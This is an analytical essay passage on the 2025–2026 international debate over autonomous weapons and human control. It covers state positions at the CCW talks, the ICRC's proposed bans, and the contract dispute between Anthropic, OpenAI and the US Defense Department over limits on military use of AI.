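Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce wartime harm to people the law protects. It accepts human control as an important way to ensure that armies obey the law, but wants each state to choose its forms and methods.

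In a December 2024 comment to the UN, summarised by the Arms Control Association, Russia also opposed putting certain terms into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. These included "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". The criticism is fair, at least for "meaningful human control", which still has no settled meaning. But Russia would prefer each state to choose its own form of human control, which would leave other states knowing even less about what to expect. If Russia were worried mainly about vagueness, it could have proposed a definition.

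The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and in September it sought flexibility in the wording on human judgment. Its delegate praised the agreed text, asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, and proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they meet their obligations. Such exchanges wouldn't bind anyone, but they might reveal which governments require approval for each target. That could do more to form shared expectations than adding another qualifier to the word "control".

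India, which also prefers further deliberation, warned the meeting against "stigmatization of emerging technologies" because it was concerned that rules might impede legitimate research. A taboo works by stigmatising what it forbids, so India's objection would apply to a taboo on autonomous weapons as well as to a treaty. A narrower taboo on killing without human approval would stigmatise one way of using the technology, but not research into it.

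### What the Red Cross and its supporters want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that existing law is not enough. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack humans without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and a machine may not recognise them. The ICRC also warns that police forces could adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

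It therefore asked for a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. For other autonomous weapons, it asked states to allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. An earlier draft included the restriction on targets, but the July 2026 draft had neither the restriction nor the ban.

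A ban on autonomous weapons that target humans is probably the closest thing in these talks to "no gas". It is short, it sets the limit at zero, and it needs no agreement on how much attention a human must pay. People would readily understand why someone broke it. However, it sorts weapons by what their sensors are set to detect, not by who decides that someone will die. A machine could still choose to destroy a tank with three soldiers inside. And a human who spent twenty seconds approving each name on a list, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, wouldn't break the ban.

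Austria, which wants a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches". It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. South Africa also wanted negotiations but warned that spreading the discussions over several forums could deepen the divisions between states. The disagreement is partly about tactics. Like the landmine treaty, a treaty that most countries join could set a clear limit even if the countries most likely to cross it stay out.

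### Two more years without a treaty mandate

In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for negotiations based on the experts' draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). Shortly before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. These counts measure different things, but support has clearly grown.

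Support for binding rules hasn't grown among the countries whose agreement was needed for consensus. The United States and Russia opposed such rules, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference told the experts to "develop" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The experts will then recommend its legal form.

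A News reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The conference kept the major powers in the talks, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and armies will have two more years to get used to weapons that choose their own targets. If Paul is right that repeated practice creates obligations, repeated use of these weapons can also make them permissible.

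### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

AI companies have also set limits, and in February 2026 Anthropic's limits brought it into open conflict with the US Defense Department. The department already used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks and wanted its contract to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused two of them: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human in the loop.

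Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence, and offered to help research ways to make them reliable. Department officials replied that they had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, but objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations beyond those in the law.

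On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, leaving the dispute unresolved that spring.

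OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows all lawful uses, but the department may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves.

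All three could say they support human control, but they would judge the same weapon differently. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones into a valley to destroy any radar it finds there, and the software picks the radars. Anthropic's terms would forbid using Claude to choose and attack the targets. The department could reply that a human was involved, because the commander chose the valley, the kind of target and the time. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. OpenAI's limit depends on where the department's rules require human control, so it might not apply to this swarm. Running the models only in the cloud would still make such a use harder.

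Anthropic's limit is therefore closer to a bright line than OpenAI's, but the reason behind it is less like a taboo. Amodei objected to mistakes, so he would have no objection if the software stopped making them. A company that believed a machine should never choose whom to kill would have to refuse even a perfectly accurate weapon. OpenAI's terms leave that question to the government, which is a respectable position in a democracy, but a foreign rival can't learn anything from the contract that it couldn't learn from the directive.

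### What would show that they share a line

The widest agreement is that humans should remain responsible. China wants humans to take "ultimate responsibility" for nuclear weapons, Russia regards the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force, and the experts' 2025 draft said that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This agreement is useful, but a person can be responsible for a decision she never made. For example, Cigna's doctors signed off on thousands of denials, and an officer could be held responsible for forty strikes after reading one page.

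Agreement on who decides is narrower. Governments mostly expect one another to keep a human in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but they don't expect one another to keep software out of the warnings and options that shape that decision. They have agreed on which conventional weapons count as autonomous, but not that a human must approve each target. The companies' terms show the same gap within one country.

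More declarations probably won't show whether expectations have converged, because governments can sign the same words and mean different things. How they respond to accusations would be better evidence. Suppose a journalist reports that an army's drones chose and killed a group of soldiers without anyone approving the attack. The army could answer that the soldiers were lawful targets, which defends its conduct under the ordinary laws of war, or that an officer did approve the attack, which accepts that the lack of approval would have been wrong. Israel's army partly gave the second answer about Lavender when it said that people made the decisions.

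One army's denial could be public relations. A shared line would be much more plausible if the accused army's allies condemned the attack even though every target was lawful, and if rivals with similar drones condemned it for the same reason and held themselves to the same standard. Nobody should hope for a comparable test with nuclear weapons, but a smaller event would be informative. For example, a government might discover that one of its warning systems could trigger a launch without a human, disclose this publicly and disconnect the system, and its rivals might then check their own.
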